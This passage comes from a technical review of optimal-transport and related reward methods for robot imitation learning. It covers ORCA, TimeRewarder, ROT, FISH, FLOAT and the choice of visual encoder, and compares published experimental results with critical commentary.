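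In Fu and colleagues' comparison, plain transport never solved the basketball task with a discount factor of 0.99, but solved it in 77 per cent of episodes with 0.9. In this task the arm must learn to grasp the ball before it can learn to carry it to the hoop. On the window-opening task, 0.9 did worse than 0.99, with 22 per cent against 54. The schedule scored between the two fixed factors on both tasks, with 42 per cent on basketball and 44 per cent on window opening. Its average over all nine tasks was 35.9 per cent, only slightly above the 35.5 per cent of a fixed 0.9. The schedule therefore removes the need to choose a factor for each task, but the matching still ignores the order of the expert frames.

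### ORCA: covering the steps in order

ORCA, short for ordered coverage alignment, is Huey and colleagues' replacement for the transport plan. It treats each demonstration frame as a step that the robot has to reach, and rewards the robot for having reached all of them in order. It first turns each cost into a number between 0 and 1,

P_tj = exp(−λ C_tj),

which is 1 when robot frame t coincides with expert frame j and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The parameter λ sets how quickly it falls. A second table K records how well the robot has covered expert frames 1 to j, in order, by time t:

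K_tj = max(K_(t−1)j, K_t(j−1) · P_tj).

The first term in the maximum preserves what the robot has already achieved. The second is the coverage of the earlier steps multiplied by how close the robot is to step j now. For the first expert frame, K_t1 is simply the best P_t1 so far. The reward at time t is

r_t = K_t(L−1) · P_tL,

where L is the last expert frame. The reward uses the current P_tL rather than its best value so far, so the robot has to stay in the finished position to keep earning.

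In the three-frame example with λ = 5, the first robot frame of the forward attempt covers the first step fully. The second is 0.1 away from the second step, so the coverage of the first two steps is exp(−0.5), or 0.61. The third is also 0.1 away from its counterpart, so its reward is 0.61 × 0.61 = 0.37. In the backward attempt, the first robot frame is just as close to the finished position, but it has barely covered the two earlier steps, so its reward is 0.0009.

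| Attempt | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.002 | 0.050 | 0.368 | 0.42 |
| Backward | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Under ORCA's recursion, the coverage of the whole demonstration equals exp(−λ × cost), where the cost is the lowest total for assigning every expert frame to a robot frame without going back in time. Unlike time warping, ORCA counts each expert frame once and adds no cost for unmatched robot frames. A robot can therefore move faster or slower than the expert, but stalling earns less because the reward comes at every step. With λ = 5, a robot that stops at the expert's second frame earns 0.08 per step, while one that has matched every frame earns 1 per step for the rest of the episode.

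The reward at time t depends only on frames up to t, so later actions cannot change it, which removes one difficulty of the transport reward. The current image alone still does not determine the reward, because the same finished position earns more if the robot went through the earlier steps. In their Meta-World tests, Huey and colleagues added the elapsed fraction of the episode to the policy's inputs, which helped the policy predict future reward.

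The choice of λ matters much as ε does for transport. Huey and colleagues used λ = 1, which gives totals in the example of 1.64 for the forward attempt and 0.93 for the backward one. The forward attempt still scores higher, but the backward one earns more than half as much. With long demonstrations, the reward can instead nearly vanish because the factors multiply. If a demonstration has 100 frames and the robot misses each by 0.1, the reward at the end is exp(−10), or about 0.00005, even with λ = 1.

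### Tests with misaligned videos

Huey and colleagues compared these rules on ten Meta-World tasks, with one video per task. They kept the first fifth of each video at its original speed and sped up the rest by a factor of five to ten. The reward used cosine distances between ResNet-50 embeddings, while the policy received the true positions from the simulator. The results therefore test the reward rather than the policy's ability to interpret images. The score is the number of time steps the task spends in its solved state, divided by the expert's number, so faster completion raises the score, which can exceed 1.

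They trained one version of ORCA with its own reward throughout, and another with the TemporalOT reward for the first half of training and the ORCA reward for the second. They also included a hand-made rule that marks a step as complete whenever the robot comes within a fixed distance of it.

| Rule | Meta-World, misaligned | Meta-World, aligned | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA after TemporalOT | 0.50 | 0.57 | 43.3 |
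| ORCA throughout | 0.49 | 0.33 | 62.7 |
| Fixed threshold | 0.16 | 0.26 | 10.4 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 | 0.43 | 6.6 |
| Plain transport | 0.04 | 0.47 | 14.7 |
| Time warping | 0.01 | 0.21 | 5.1 |

On the misaligned videos, ORCA scored more than four times as high as TemporalOT, though its lead varied by task. It scored 1.25 on pushing a bottle with a stick, against 0.36 for TemporalOT, but no method did well on basketball or on pushing a small cylinder. Huey and colleagues report that TemporalOT teaches robots to move at a slow, even pace. A robot learning to open a door spent the same amount of time on each frame of the video and ran out of time.

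The misalignment is severe, and ORCA is designed to tolerate this kind. In a second test, Huey and colleagues varied the misalignment on three tasks by speeding up or slowing down random segments. TemporalOT got much worse at every level, and ORCA stayed ahead throughout. ORCA's performance dropped more when the demonstration contained slow segments than when it contained fast ones.

Plain transport may score higher with less smoothing. In Meta-World, Huey and colleagues set ε to 1, which is strong smoothing for cosine distances. In the three-frame example, an ε of 0.4 already blurred the plan. Huey and colleagues did not report results for plain transport on the misaligned videos with a smaller ε.

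With aligned videos, plain transport scored about as well as TemporalOT, 0.47 against 0.43, with standard errors of 0.03. This is surprising because TemporalOT was far ahead in Fu and colleagues' results. One likely reason is that Huey and colleagues used the three-frame comparison in the cost for every method on Meta-World, so their plain transport already included one of TemporalOT's two changes. The tasks also impose some order, since an arm cannot push a door open before reaching it, and ignoring order in the reward matters less when most wrong orders are physically impossible.

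In the humanoid tests, a simulated body had to raise or lower its arms without falling over. There was no expert, so Huey and colleagues made each demonstration by drawing ten poses between the start and the goal. They found standard image encoders too noisy, so they trained a network to predict joint positions from the image and measured distances between the predictions. They also added a reward for staying upright. The score is the number of successful steps out of 120. The paper's summary gives a 6.6-fold improvement over the best frame-matching method, meaning TemporalOT. However, plain transport did better than TemporalOT in these tests, and the improvement over plain transport is about threefold, or fourfold when ORCA runs throughout.

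### What pretraining does for ORCA

Training first with TemporalOT raised ORCA's score from 0.33 to 0.57 on aligned videos, made no difference on misaligned ones and lowered it on the humanoid. This initial training seems to help when TemporalOT can teach the robot something useful, and otherwise to waste half of the training.

The stick task shows why ORCA can need help from TemporalOT. The arm starts each episode near the stick. A robot trained only with ORCA went straight to the bottle and pushed it without picking up the stick. It had passed close enough to the stick to get partial credit for the earlier steps, and it collected high rewards for the later ones. TemporalOT makes the robot spend time on every step. Its policy did not pick up the stick either, but it gave ORCA a better starting point, and the robot then learned to grasp the stick quickly and push the bottle with it.

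A better ordering rule also cannot add information that the distances lack. When ORCA failed, the robot usually followed the general movement of the demonstration but missed details such as lining up the gripper with the object. Huey and colleagues suspect that the distance between frames reflects the arm's movement more than such details, so most steps look fairly well covered even when the arm has not touched anything. Fu and colleagues saw the same failure with TemporalOT. Their robot had to put a brown block, close in colour to the table, into a hole, but it moved its arm to the right place without the block.

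### Learning progress instead of matching frames

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, do without matching. They train a network to look at two frames of an expert video and predict how far apart they are in time. For frames u and v of a video with T frames, the target is

d_uv = (v − u) / (T − 1),

which is positive if v comes later and negative if it comes earlier. When the robot practises, its reward for each step is the predicted distance between its previous frame and its current one. With perfect predictions, a rollout that copies the demonstration earns 1 in total. One that runs it backwards earns −1, and a robot that stands still earns 0.

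The training pairs include frames in both orders, so the network learns what going backwards looks like without seeing failed attempts. Without the reversed pairs, performance dropped sharply on basketball and on pushing with the stick, where failed grasps are common and the network scored them as progress. The method samples pairs with probability proportional to 1/|v − u|, which favours frames that are close together, because the reward depends on small changes between neighbouring frames.

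Liu and colleagues trained TimeRewarder on 100 expert videos for each of ten Meta-World tasks and gave the robot an added signal when it succeeded. After 200,000 steps of practice, success was nearly perfect on nine tasks. The method also beat the detailed reward hand-written by Meta-World's designers on nine tasks. In one comparison, a robot made the motion of opening a window in mid-air without touching the handle. Two other learned progress measures rewarded this motion, but TimeRewarder's estimate rose only when the robot actually moved the window.

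The transport methods did poorly in the same tests, for which Liu and colleagues had widened the range of starting positions for the robot and the objects. They argue that transport rewards need starting states almost the same as the expert's. Appearance alone can be enough to match frames when both videos begin with the same arrangement, but if the objects start elsewhere, a frame from the right stage of the task may look less like the expert's frame than one from the wrong stage. TemporalOT did no better than plain transport or discount scheduling, and its success was close to zero when the trajectories differed. ORCA sometimes beat discount scheduling, but its results varied widely from task to task.

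They give two reasons for ORCA's uneven results. One is that ORCA multiplies over all steps, which shrinks the reward in long tasks. The other is that it lets a robot skip frames without penalty. Skipping a frame does lower the reward, because the frame's P stays in the product, but the reduction can be small. With λ = 1 and a distance of 0.1, the factor is 0.90, so the robot loses only a tenth of the reward. The robot that pushed the bottle without the stick exploited this small penalty.

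The comparison does not show that learned progress is better in every setting. The transport methods had 200,000 practice steps here, a fifth of what Fu and colleagues and Huey and colleagues allowed on Meta-World. The discount factor was the standard 0.99, and plain transport had done worse with that value in Fu and colleagues' tests. The policies also had to work from images. However, the transport methods could compare each rollout with the closest of the 100 videos, which should have reduced the differences in starting position.

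TimeRewarder needs many videos, whereas ORCA works from one. When Liu and colleagues trained TimeRewarder on a single robot video for three tasks, success was low. Adding 20 videos of people doing the same task improved success substantially, although the human videos alone were not enough. These results do not show that TimeRewarder can replace matching for a user who has only one demonstration.

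Repeated positions are also a problem for TimeRewarder. Suppose a hand reaches for a drawer, puts something in and comes back the same way. The same image can then be four steps or one step from the end, and a network that sees single frames will predict about 2.5 steps for both. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the network several past frames at once, much as TemporalOT compares short stretches of video.

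### Whether the transport plan is needed

Besides matching each robot frame to the nearest expert frame, Dong and colleagues tested a second rule that needs no transport plan. This segment rule cuts the demonstration into as many consecutive segments as the rollout has frames, and compares each robot frame only with its own segment. If both videos are the same length, it compares frame 1 with frame 1, frame 2 with frame 2, and so on. In the three-frame example, the segment rule scores −0.2 for the forward attempt and −1.8 for the backward one.

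They compared both rules with plain transport and TemporalOT on nine Meta-World tasks, with two demonstrations and a million steps of practice:

| Rule | Average success |
|---|---|
| TemporalOT | 50 per cent |
| Segment rule, smoothed over time | 49 per cent |
| Segment rule | 46 per cent |
| Plain transport | 44 per cent |
| Nearest frame | 0 per cent |

The nearest-frame rule failed on every task, and the example shows why it can fail. A robot that never leaves the starting position matches the expert's first frame exactly at every step and gets a total of 0, the highest possible score. Plain transport prevents this because it has to match the robot's frames to the whole demonstration. The segment rule also prevents it, by assigning each robot frame a place in the demonstration in advance.

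Dong and colleagues conclude that matching rules that ignore order lead to little or no learning when the robot has to practise. That is true of the nearest-frame rule but not of plain transport, which also ignores order and still reached 44 per cent. Their results suggest that covering the whole demonstration matters most and that order adds a smaller gain. The segment rule beat plain transport on all nine tasks, but mostly by a few percentage points or less.

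When the robot learned from fixed datasets instead of practising, the four rules performed almost equally well. Their total scores on nine datasets of simulated walking ranged from 752 to 759 with a carefully tuned learning algorithm. Order mattered more with more demonstrations. As the number rose from 1 to 20, the two rules that ignore order got worse, while TemporalOT and the segment rule held steady. The transport plan also takes time to compute. With 20 demonstrations, computing the rewards for one large dataset took 48 minutes with plain transport and 58 minutes with TemporalOT, compared with 20 minutes to train the policy.

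A transport plan therefore seems to add little if the robot and the expert move at the same pace. The segment rule depends on equal pace even more than TemporalOT, whose mask lets a frame match slightly earlier or later ones. The segment rule would have the same trouble with an expert who waits for 80 frames before starting.

These results also may not carry over to rewards computed from video. All 23 of Dong and colleagues' fixed datasets consist of state vectors, which list quantities such as joint angles directly. The policies in the Meta-World tests used images, but the paper names no encoder for the rewards and lists measuring distances in the original state space as a limitation. With image embeddings, noise in individual distances could affect a frame-by-frame comparison more than a transport plan that can match a frame to any of several nearby frames.

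## Training a robot on the reward

The transport rewards for a rollout all arrive after it ends. Learning algorithms that reuse stored experience can work with this delay. The program saves each step's image, action, reward and next image in a replay buffer. The algorithm then updates the policy on random batches from the buffer, including steps from much earlier rollouts.

Haldar and colleagues built Regularized Optimal Transport (ROT), the method presented in *Watch and Match*, on this scheme. ROT trains two networks by an approach known as actor-critic learning. The actor is the policy. The critic, Q(s, a), estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the robot takes action a in situation s. Training moves this estimate towards

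y = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + γ³ Q(s_(t+3), a_(t+3)),

which combines three stored rewards with the critic's own estimate for the situation three steps later. The discount factor γ is 0.99. ROT trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate. The actor's weights then change so that its actions get higher values of Q. The transport reward therefore influences the policy only through the critic, and a poor critic can spoil training even when the reward is good.

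### Why a cloned policy forgets

ROT starts with behaviour cloning, which minimises the average of ‖a^e − π(s^e)‖², the squared difference between the expert's action and the policy's action in the same situation. This teaches the robot to do the task roughly before it practises. It also means ROT needs the expert's recorded actions as well as the video.

Training the cloned policy further on transport rewards alone works badly. The critic starts with random weights, so at first its estimates contain no information about which actions are better. The actor follows these estimates, and its performance drops immediately. Haldar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must steer around an obstacle to the opposite corner of a map, given a single demonstration. The cloned policy failed both before and after further training on transport rewards. In their simulated tests, starting from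 a cloned policy without further protection was not significantly different from training from scratch.

ROT protects the cloned policy by keeping a cloning term in the actor's objective:

maximise (1 − λ) · mean of Q(s, π(s)) − α λ · mean of ‖a^e − π(s^e)‖².

The first mean is taken over situations from the robot's own rollouts, and the second over situations from the demonstrations. The constant α is 0.03. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly the actor must stay close to the expert's actions. With this term, the agent in the obstacle example reached the goal even from starting points away from the expert's path.

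### The soft Q-filter

Earlier methods reduced the cloning weight on a schedule chosen by hand. ROT computes it with a rule called soft Q-filtering:

λ = the share of stored situations in which Q(s, π_BC(s)) > Q(s, π(s)).

Here π_BC is a frozen copy of the cloned policy. If the critic gives the cloned policy's action a higher value than the current policy's in 192 of a batch's 256 situations, λ is 0.75 and the cloning term gets a large weight. If the cloned policy's action later has the higher value in only 26 situations, λ falls to about 0.1 and the current policy mostly follows the reward.

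The rule depends on the same critic whose early errors make the cloning term necessary. At the first update, the current policy and its frozen copy are identical, so the formula gives λ = 0. The cloning term takes effect only after the policy has changed and the critic gives the cloned actions higher values. In the experiments, the rule still matched a carefully designed schedule that lowered λ from 1 to 0 over 20,000 steps, and it sometimes led to faster learning. Its main benefit is removing the need to tune a schedule.

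Haldar and colleagues tested ROT on 20 simulated tasks with image observations. On average, it reached 90 per cent of the expert's performance 7.8 times faster than the strongest alternative on each task. The median ratio is only about 3.7, because two very large ratios raise the average: 50 for closing a drawer and 35 for spinning an object with a finger. On one pushing task, an adversarial method was almost twice as fast as ROT. ROT also learned faster than an algorithm that had the real task reward but no demonstrations. When that algorithm started from the same cloned policy and used the same cloning term, ROT nearly matched it, which suggests that the transport reward was nearly as useful as the real one in these simulations.

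### A changing encoder changes the reward

ROT trains its encoder together with the policy, which makes the reward unstable. Suppose a robot frame has the embedding (1, 0) and its matching expert frame has (0.8, 0.6), so their cosine distance is 0.2. After some training, the encoder maps the same expert frame to (0.6, 0.8), while the robot frame's embedding stays the same. The distance is now 0.4, so the cost of that match has doubled even though the robot has done nothing differently. An update that draws all embeddings closer together would instead raise every reward without any improvement in behaviour. In both cases the critic has to relearn values it had already estimated.

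ROT's slowly updated copy of the encoder reduces changes in the reward function, but the paper gives two accounts of how the copy is updated. The main text refers to Polyak averaging, which moves each of the copy's weights a small fraction of the way towards the current encoder's weight at every update. The appendix instead describes replacing the copy's weights with the current ones every 20,000 steps. With the second method, the reward function stays the same between replacements and then changes abruptly. The replay buffer holds 150,000 steps, and ROT's pseudocode does not recompute old rewards, so one batch can mix rewards from several versions of the encoder.

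Training on the real robot lasted only about 6,000 steps. If the copy was updated every 20,000 steps there too, it never changed, and the robot learned from a fixed encoder trained by behaviour cloning. ROT's robot results would then be no evidence that the slow copy solves the problem over long training.

### Fourteen tasks on a real arm

In the 2022 robot test, a commercial robot arm called the xArm attempted 14 tasks, such as closing a door, hanging up a mug, stacking cups and pouring almonds. For each task, a person steered the arm through one demonstration with a joystick. The robot then practised for one hour, and Haldar and colleagues evaluated it from 20 starting positions.

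ROT succeeded in 90.1 per cent of attempts, behaviour cloning in 36.1 per cent, and an adversarial method in 14.6 per cent. The adversarial method started from the same cloned policy as ROT and used the same soft Q-filter, so the comparison mainly tests the reward. It did worse than cloning alone, so an hour of practice made the cloned policy worse. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to slow learning early in training. The test shows that transport rewards can work within an hour, but not that the adversarial reward would fail with more time.

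ROT did much worse on the hardest version of a peg task and on pressing a switch. From the camera's position, a peg inside the box looked much like a peg behind it, and a pressed switch looked much like an unpressed one. Haldar and colleagues suggest adding cameras or touch sensors for such cases.

Only the starting position varied between attempts. Because the camera and the goals stayed fixed, the goal always appeared in the same part of the image, and the end of the demonstration showed almost exactly what success would look like. In at least five tasks, the robot already held the object when the attempt began. The test does not show whether the reward still works if someone moves the mug holder or the camera, changes the lighting, or asks the robot to find and grasp the mug first.

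### FISH: learning a correction

In *Teach a Robot to FISH*, Haldar, Pari and colleagues (2023) addressed some of these gaps by moving the objects or the robot between attempts. Their method, Fast Imitation of Skills from Humans (FISH), uses one to three demonstrations, totaling less than a minute, and at most 20 minutes of practice.

FISH leaves the first policy unchanged and trains a second network, the residual policy, to correct it:

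a = a^b + a^r.

Here a^b is the action of the base policy and a^r is the correction. The base policy can be very simple. On some robots it replayed the expert's recorded actions, and on the xArm it averaged the actions taken at the most similar demonstration images. The residual policy receives the base action and the embedding of the current image, and learns from transport rewards with the same actor-critic method as ROT.

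FISH also freezes the encoder after training it by behaviour cloning on the demonstrations, so the distance between any two images stays the same. In ten trials of picking up a dollar bill, the robot succeeded eight times with the frozen encoder and never with one that kept changing. It flipped a bagel in 90 per cent of trials with either encoder. Freezing does not guarantee a good reward, however, as encoders trained on large outside image collections did much worse on both tasks.

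A person can restrict the correction to certain directions of movement. In the bagel task, the residual policy adjusted only the vertical direction, which sped up learning and reduced the risk of harmful movements. ROT, by contrast, explored with every joint of a robot hand and made its fingers collide. Choosing the directions requires some knowledge of the task, but FISH did better than the strongest alternatives even without restrictions.

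Haldar and colleagues tested nine tasks on three robots: a Stretch, which is a mobile robot, an Allegro Hand, which has four fingers, and an xArm. The table gives the average success rate over three tasks per robot:

| Method | Stretch | Allegro Hand | xArm | All nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISH | 100% | 93% | 87% | 93% |
| ROT | 20% | 0% | 53% | 24% |
| Behaviour cloning | 7% | 0% | 37% | 14% |
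| Adversarial method | 0% | 0% | 13% | 4% |

ROT's 24 per cent is far below its earlier 90.1 per cent. The tasks, robots and practice times all differ, so the drop does not measure the effect of moving the objects, but it shows that the earlier result does not carry over automatically to less controlled conditions. The percentages are also coarse because each task had ten trials on the hand and the xArm and only five on the Stretch.

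Untrained corrections still lower the robot's success at the start of practice. In the bagel task, they reduced the base policy's success to zero. Haldar and colleagues tried to keep the corrections small during this phase with the soft Q-filter, but final success fell from 90 to 40 per cent for the bagel and from 80 to 40 per cent for the dollar bill. The filter kept the corrections too close to zero to fix the base policy's mistakes.

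The base policy has to suit the task too. Replaying the expert's actions led to 80 per cent success with the dollar bill but only 10 per cent with the bagel. Looking up similar images led to 90 per cent success with the bagel and none with the bill. Corrections also do not work for every new object. The xArm failed completely with a flatbread, which is softer than a bagel and needs a different flipping movement, and the hand could not pick up a wallet.

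### A visual reward for a policy that can feel

In *See to Touch*, Guzey and colleagues fitted a robot hand with 15 touch sensors. The policy received both touch readings and camera images, but the transport reward used only the images. As in FISH, the robot replayed one demonstration and learned corrections to it. This learning took up to 30 minutes per task.

Across six tasks, including unstacking bowls and opening a mint box, the hand succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts, with ten attempts per task. The other versions succeeded less than half as often, or only slightly more than that:

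| Policy input | Reward input | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Images and touch | Images | 73% |
| Touch | Touch | 38% |
| Images and touch | Images and touch | 35% |
| Images | Images | 31% |

Touch readings are useful as an input to the policy because they show how hard the fingers press. Without them, the hand never turned over an eraser and opened the mint box only once in ten attempts. Touch readings cause trouble in the reward because different behaviours can produce similar readings. Pinching the fingers together gives readings much like those from holding a thin object, and some policies learned to pinch. Adding a sensor to the reward is therefore risky if the robot can reproduce the sensor's readings without doing the task.

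Guzey and colleagues achieved an average success rate of 73 per cent when they matched the last ten robot frames to the expert's final frame, but only 30 per cent when they matched all frames of both videos. They explain that, with all frames, the transport plan matched early robot frames to late expert frames and late robot frames to early expert ones, so failed attempts could receive high rewards. Matching to the final frame avoids this problem but, like using any goal image, does not measure how the robot got there.

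Guzey and colleagues also moved the camera, which ROT's robot test had left fixed. They kept the old demonstration and trained the bowl-unstacking policy from each new viewpoint. Success fell from nine in ten attempts to six after a shift of 2 centimetres, to two after shifts of 2 to 10 centimetres, and to one after a shift of 12 centimetres with a rotation. The expert's frames and the robot's frames now came from different viewpoints, and the encoder had not learned to treat the two views alike. The decline is steep, although the success rates are rough because the experiment was small.

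### Labelling recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed collection of recorded attempts, with no new practice. Optimal transport can supply the reward it needs for each recorded step. *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning* (2023) introduces Optimal Transport Reward labelling (OTR), which matches each recorded attempt to one or more expert demonstrations and stores the resulting rewards with the data. Any offline learning algorithm can then use them. The paper reports the same performance as with a reward specified in advance. According to the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Luo and colleagues, who developed OTR, also found it more robust than competing methods on datasets with diverse behaviour.

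Labelling recorded data with rewards avoids several difficulties of live training. The program computes every reward once, before learning begins, so neither the encoder nor the rewards change while the policy learns. The robot can't exploit an error in the reward by trying behaviour missing from the recordings, but the policy can't collect data about that behaviour either.

The distance still has to reflect success. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (Qu, Li and Zhang, 2026) labels data with distances in a learned space, but uses the nearest expert embeddings instead of a transport plan. The label is the average of −log(1 + d/σ) over these embeddings, where d is the distance to each and σ sets the scale. The encoder takes physical states rather than images, and is part of a diffusion model, a network that here learns to remove noise from short stretches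 of recorded movement.

They tested their reward on simulated walking, using one expert recording and a million steps from a mediocre policy. On a scale where the expert scored 131, a four-legged body scored 124 with their reward, 114 with a reward based on distances between raw states, and 93 with a constant reward. An offline algorithm can therefore reach 93 just by staying close to the recorded actions. On a one-legged body, the three scores were 68, 61 and 60, so the choice of reward mattered less.

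The method failed on one door-opening dataset, where it scored 11 while the best alternative scored 101. Qu and colleagues suspect that their embeddings reflect the phase of a task more than its success. A failed reach for the handle may lie closer to the expert's reach than a successful push does, and so get a higher reward.

### Detecting failures during deployment

The transport cost can also show when a trained robot needs help. *ARMADA* describes a system in which people supervise several robots and step in when an alarm sounds. Its failure detector, FLOAT, compares the current rollout with every demonstration used to train the policy. The FLOAT index is the lowest of the resulting transport costs:

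λ(rollout) = min over demonstrations n of Σ_i Σ_j C_ij μ_ij.

This λ is unrelated to the cloning weight in ROT. The system computes the embeddings with the policy's own encoder and updates the index as the robot works. It sets the alarm threshold at a high percentile of the index values from successful rollouts. After an alarm, the robot moves back to the latest point where the index was at most a fifth of its current value, while a person restores the scene.

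In tests on four real tasks, with 50 demonstrations each, FLOAT reached an average accuracy of nearly 95 per cent. Accuracy here is the average of how often the alarm sounded in failed rollouts and how often it stayed off in successful ones. In a more detailed comparison on two tasks, FLOAT scored 94.5 per cent for pouring marbles but only 80.2 per cent for hanging up a mug. A detector that measured only the distance from the current frame to its 50 nearest expert frames scored 64.9 and 51.5 per cent on these tasks. Comparing whole sequences seems to help distinguish brief deviations from lasting ones.

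FLOAT can still raise a false alarm when a robot takes unusually long to grasp a mug but then succeeds, and it can react late to a small early mistake. An alarm requires less of the transport cost than training does, because it needs only one number that separates good rollouts from bad ones, not a correct reward for every frame, and the policy does not learn to exploit that number. *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance* (2026) uses the same kind of cost during reinforcement learning to detect when the robot's attempts depart from the expert's. Tian and colleagues have also used transport rewards to fine-tune pretrained robot policies.

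### Matching physical states instead of images

Two methods from 2026 apply transport to physical states and so need no image encoder. FOCUS, by Cândido Ramos and colleagues, compares pairs of consecutive simulator states. Zou and colleagues compare short histories of a humanoid's pose and velocity, each with ten frames of 239 numbers. Every number has a known meaning, such as the angle of a knee, and its scaling stays fixed during training. Lighting, backgrounds and camera positions do not affect the distances.

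FOCUS also uses a differentiable simulator, which calculates how small changes in an action affect the states that follow. The policy can therefore learn from the gradient of the transport-based reward rather than only by trial and error. On a simulated human body with 152 muscles, FOCUS came close to the expert's performance, while methods without gradients scored far lower. Cândido Ramos and colleagues also trained policies on the same reward without gradients, and these did worse on all four tasks, so much of the advantage may come from the simulator. Transport also seems to help, since replacing it with direct frame-by-frame distances lowered the average score on every task.

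The reward can change during training even when the features are fixed. Zou and colleagues refit their reward network after every batch of rollouts and rescale its scores by their median and spread, so the same movement can earn a different reward later in training. Their results also show why the score needs checking against behaviour. When the humanoid started from its default pose, it walked with their method but fell 129 times in 1,024 episodes, while with an adversarial method it never fell because it stood almost still.

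These methods avoid the encoder problem only when someone can measure the same physical quantities for the expert and the robot. A simulator provides these quantities directly, and Zou and colleagues obtained them by converting a recorded human walk into robot joint movements. The positions of objects on a real table are harder to measure.

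## Which visual encoders give a usable reward

Without measured object positions, the reward has to come from embeddings, and an encoder that works well for a policy can still give a poor reward. Suppose an encoder outputs three numbers, two for the arm and one for a block. The expert's last frame, with both the arm and the block at the goal, has the embedding (1, 0, 0.1). A robot that moves its arm to the goal but leaves the block behind produces (1, 0, 0), which is a cosine distance of 0.005 from the expert's embedding. Another robot delivers the block but ends with its arm in a slightly different pose, producing (0.9, 0.3, 0.1). Its distance is 0.051, about ten times as large, so it earns less reward even though it has done the task.

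A policy network could learn to give the block's number a large weight, but the cosine distance has no weights to train. *ViBe* (2026) trains a policy to control a humanoid from camera images, and its extractor can compensate for the choice of encoder by learning which parts of the encoder's output to use. When the task was to turn a cube until a chosen face was vertical, the extractor worked about equally well with DINOv3 and SigLIP2, two recent general-purpose image encoders, and with Theia, a smaller one. The standard deviation of their success rates was only 2.8 per cent, but encoders differ far more when the reward compares their outputs with a fixed distance.

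### Fourteen encoders under one reward

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control, Not All Policy Learning Methods*, carried out the main controlled comparison. They took 14 ready-made encoders and froze them:

| What the encoder learned to do | Encoders |
|---|---|
| Give two views of one image similar vectors | MoCo v2, MoCo v3, SwAV, SimSiam, DINO |
| Give matching parts of two views similar vectors | DenseCL, PixPro |
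| Match both whole views and their parts | VICRegL |
| Fill in hidden parts of an image | MAE |
| Match two views and fill in hidden parts | iBOT |
| Represent video frames | VFS, R3M, VIP |
| Match images to their captions | CLIP |

Of the 21 simulated tasks, eight came from Meta-World, eight from Robosuite, which has several robot arms, and five from Franka-Kitchen, where an arm opens doors and turns knobs. None of the encoders had been trained on images from these environments. For each encoder and task, Hu and colleagues trained three policies with ROT, which combines transport rewards with behaviour cloning. Each policy used one demonstration, cosine distances, a million practice steps and a different random seed. They tested each policy 100 times and averaged the middle half of the success rates to limit the effect of extreme results.

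MAE, a masked autoencoder, scored close to zero in all three environments. R3M, trained on human video for robotics, was the best encoder for behaviour cloning but reached only 25 per cent with the transport reward, the second-lowest score. DenseCL and PixPro, which emphasise local detail, also did poorly. The strong encoders, including MoCo v2, VICRegL and DINO, had all learned to map two views of the same image to similar vectors.

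Some visual encoders are trained by making two altered copies of a photograph, for example by cropping it differently, and adjusting the encoder until the copies have similar vectors. The encoder therefore learns distances between vectors directly. MAE instead hides three quarters of each image, and a second network reconstructs the missing pixels from the encoder's output. The second network can learn to decode almost any arrangement of numbers, so this training doesn't require similar scenes to have similar vectors.

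R3M's low score is harder to explain. Its training gives similar vectors to frames that are close together in time, which should help the distance between vectors track progress on a task. The training also aligns video with language and pushes many entries of each vector towards zero. Hu and colleagues did not measure the effect of each part separately.

The encoder also supplied the policy's input, so a low score could come from the policy rather than the reward. That is unlikely for R3M, given its cloning results. For MAE, Hu and colleagues argue that the reward must have caused the low scores, because they stayed at zero on most tasks despite ROT's cloning term. This is weaker evidence, since cloning from a single demonstration may fail too. A cleaner test would give every policy the same input and change only the reward's encoder.

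They also trained policies by reinforcement learning with the simulators' own rewards, but these results were too noisy to rank the encoders. Repeating the Meta-World experiment with six different seeds changed R3M's success rate by about 25 percentage points. The transport reward produced much more consistent results, so the gap between MAE and the best encoders is hard to dismiss as chance.

To find out what makes an encoder good for cloning, Hu and colleagues trained a single linear layer to predict 57 quantities from each embedding, including joint positions and object locations. In Franka-Kitchen, encoders with lower prediction errors tended to produce better cloned policies, with a correlation of −0.78 between error and success (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). A linear layer tests whether the embedding contains the information. The embedding in the block example would pass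 easily, because the layer could multiply the third number by ten and ignore the other two, but the cosine distance would still favour the robot that left the block behind.

### The transport plan between two expert videos

A quick way to check an encoder for rewards is to match two expert videos of the same task. Both show roughly the same behaviour at the same pace, so each frame should match frames from about the same point in the other video, and the largest entries of the transport plan should lie near the diagonal. Hu and colleagues plotted this plan for opening a door in Meta-World. The weight was concentrated near the diagonal with MoCo v2 but not with MAE, because with MAE each frame was about equally similar to nearly every frame of the other video.

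A flat transport plan means the distances barely distinguish the beginning of the task from the end, so reaching a later stage earns little extra reward. If the plan is flat only in a square patch on the diagonal, the frames of that stage are nearly interchangeable, as happens when the expert pauses. Bright areas away from the diagonal mean different stages look alike, as when the arm passes the same place on its way to the object and back.

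Setting ε too large can also flatten a plan. Hu and colleagues do not list ε among their training settings, so it is unclear how much smoothing contributed to MAE's flat plan.

A clear diagonal does not guarantee a useful reward either. The arm moves in nearly the same way in both expert videos, so an encoder that records only the arm can produce a perfect diagonal. Fu and colleagues also show robots that broadly followed the expert's motion but failed to grab a door handle, touch a knob, or pick up a red block or a blue stick.

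A better check would add a third video in which the arm makes the right movement but leaves the object behind. If the third video's transport cost is almost as low as the second successful video's, the reward will not teach the robot to move the object, even if the diagonal is clear.

Hu and colleagues also compared the transport rewards with the simulators' hand-designed rewards, step by step, on two Meta-World tasks. The two rose and fell together closely for MoCo v2, less closely for R3M and hardly at all for MAE. This comparison does include information about the object, but it used only one rollout after training. If MAE's policy made no progress in that rollout, its reward had little to track, so the plot may exaggerate the difference between the encoders.

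### Embeddings in a narrow cone

Hu and colleagues suggest that MAE's embeddings all point in similar directions. The idea comes from research showing that some language models trained to fill in missing words have this problem. They offer it as a hypothesis for MAE and report no measurements of the angles between its embeddings.

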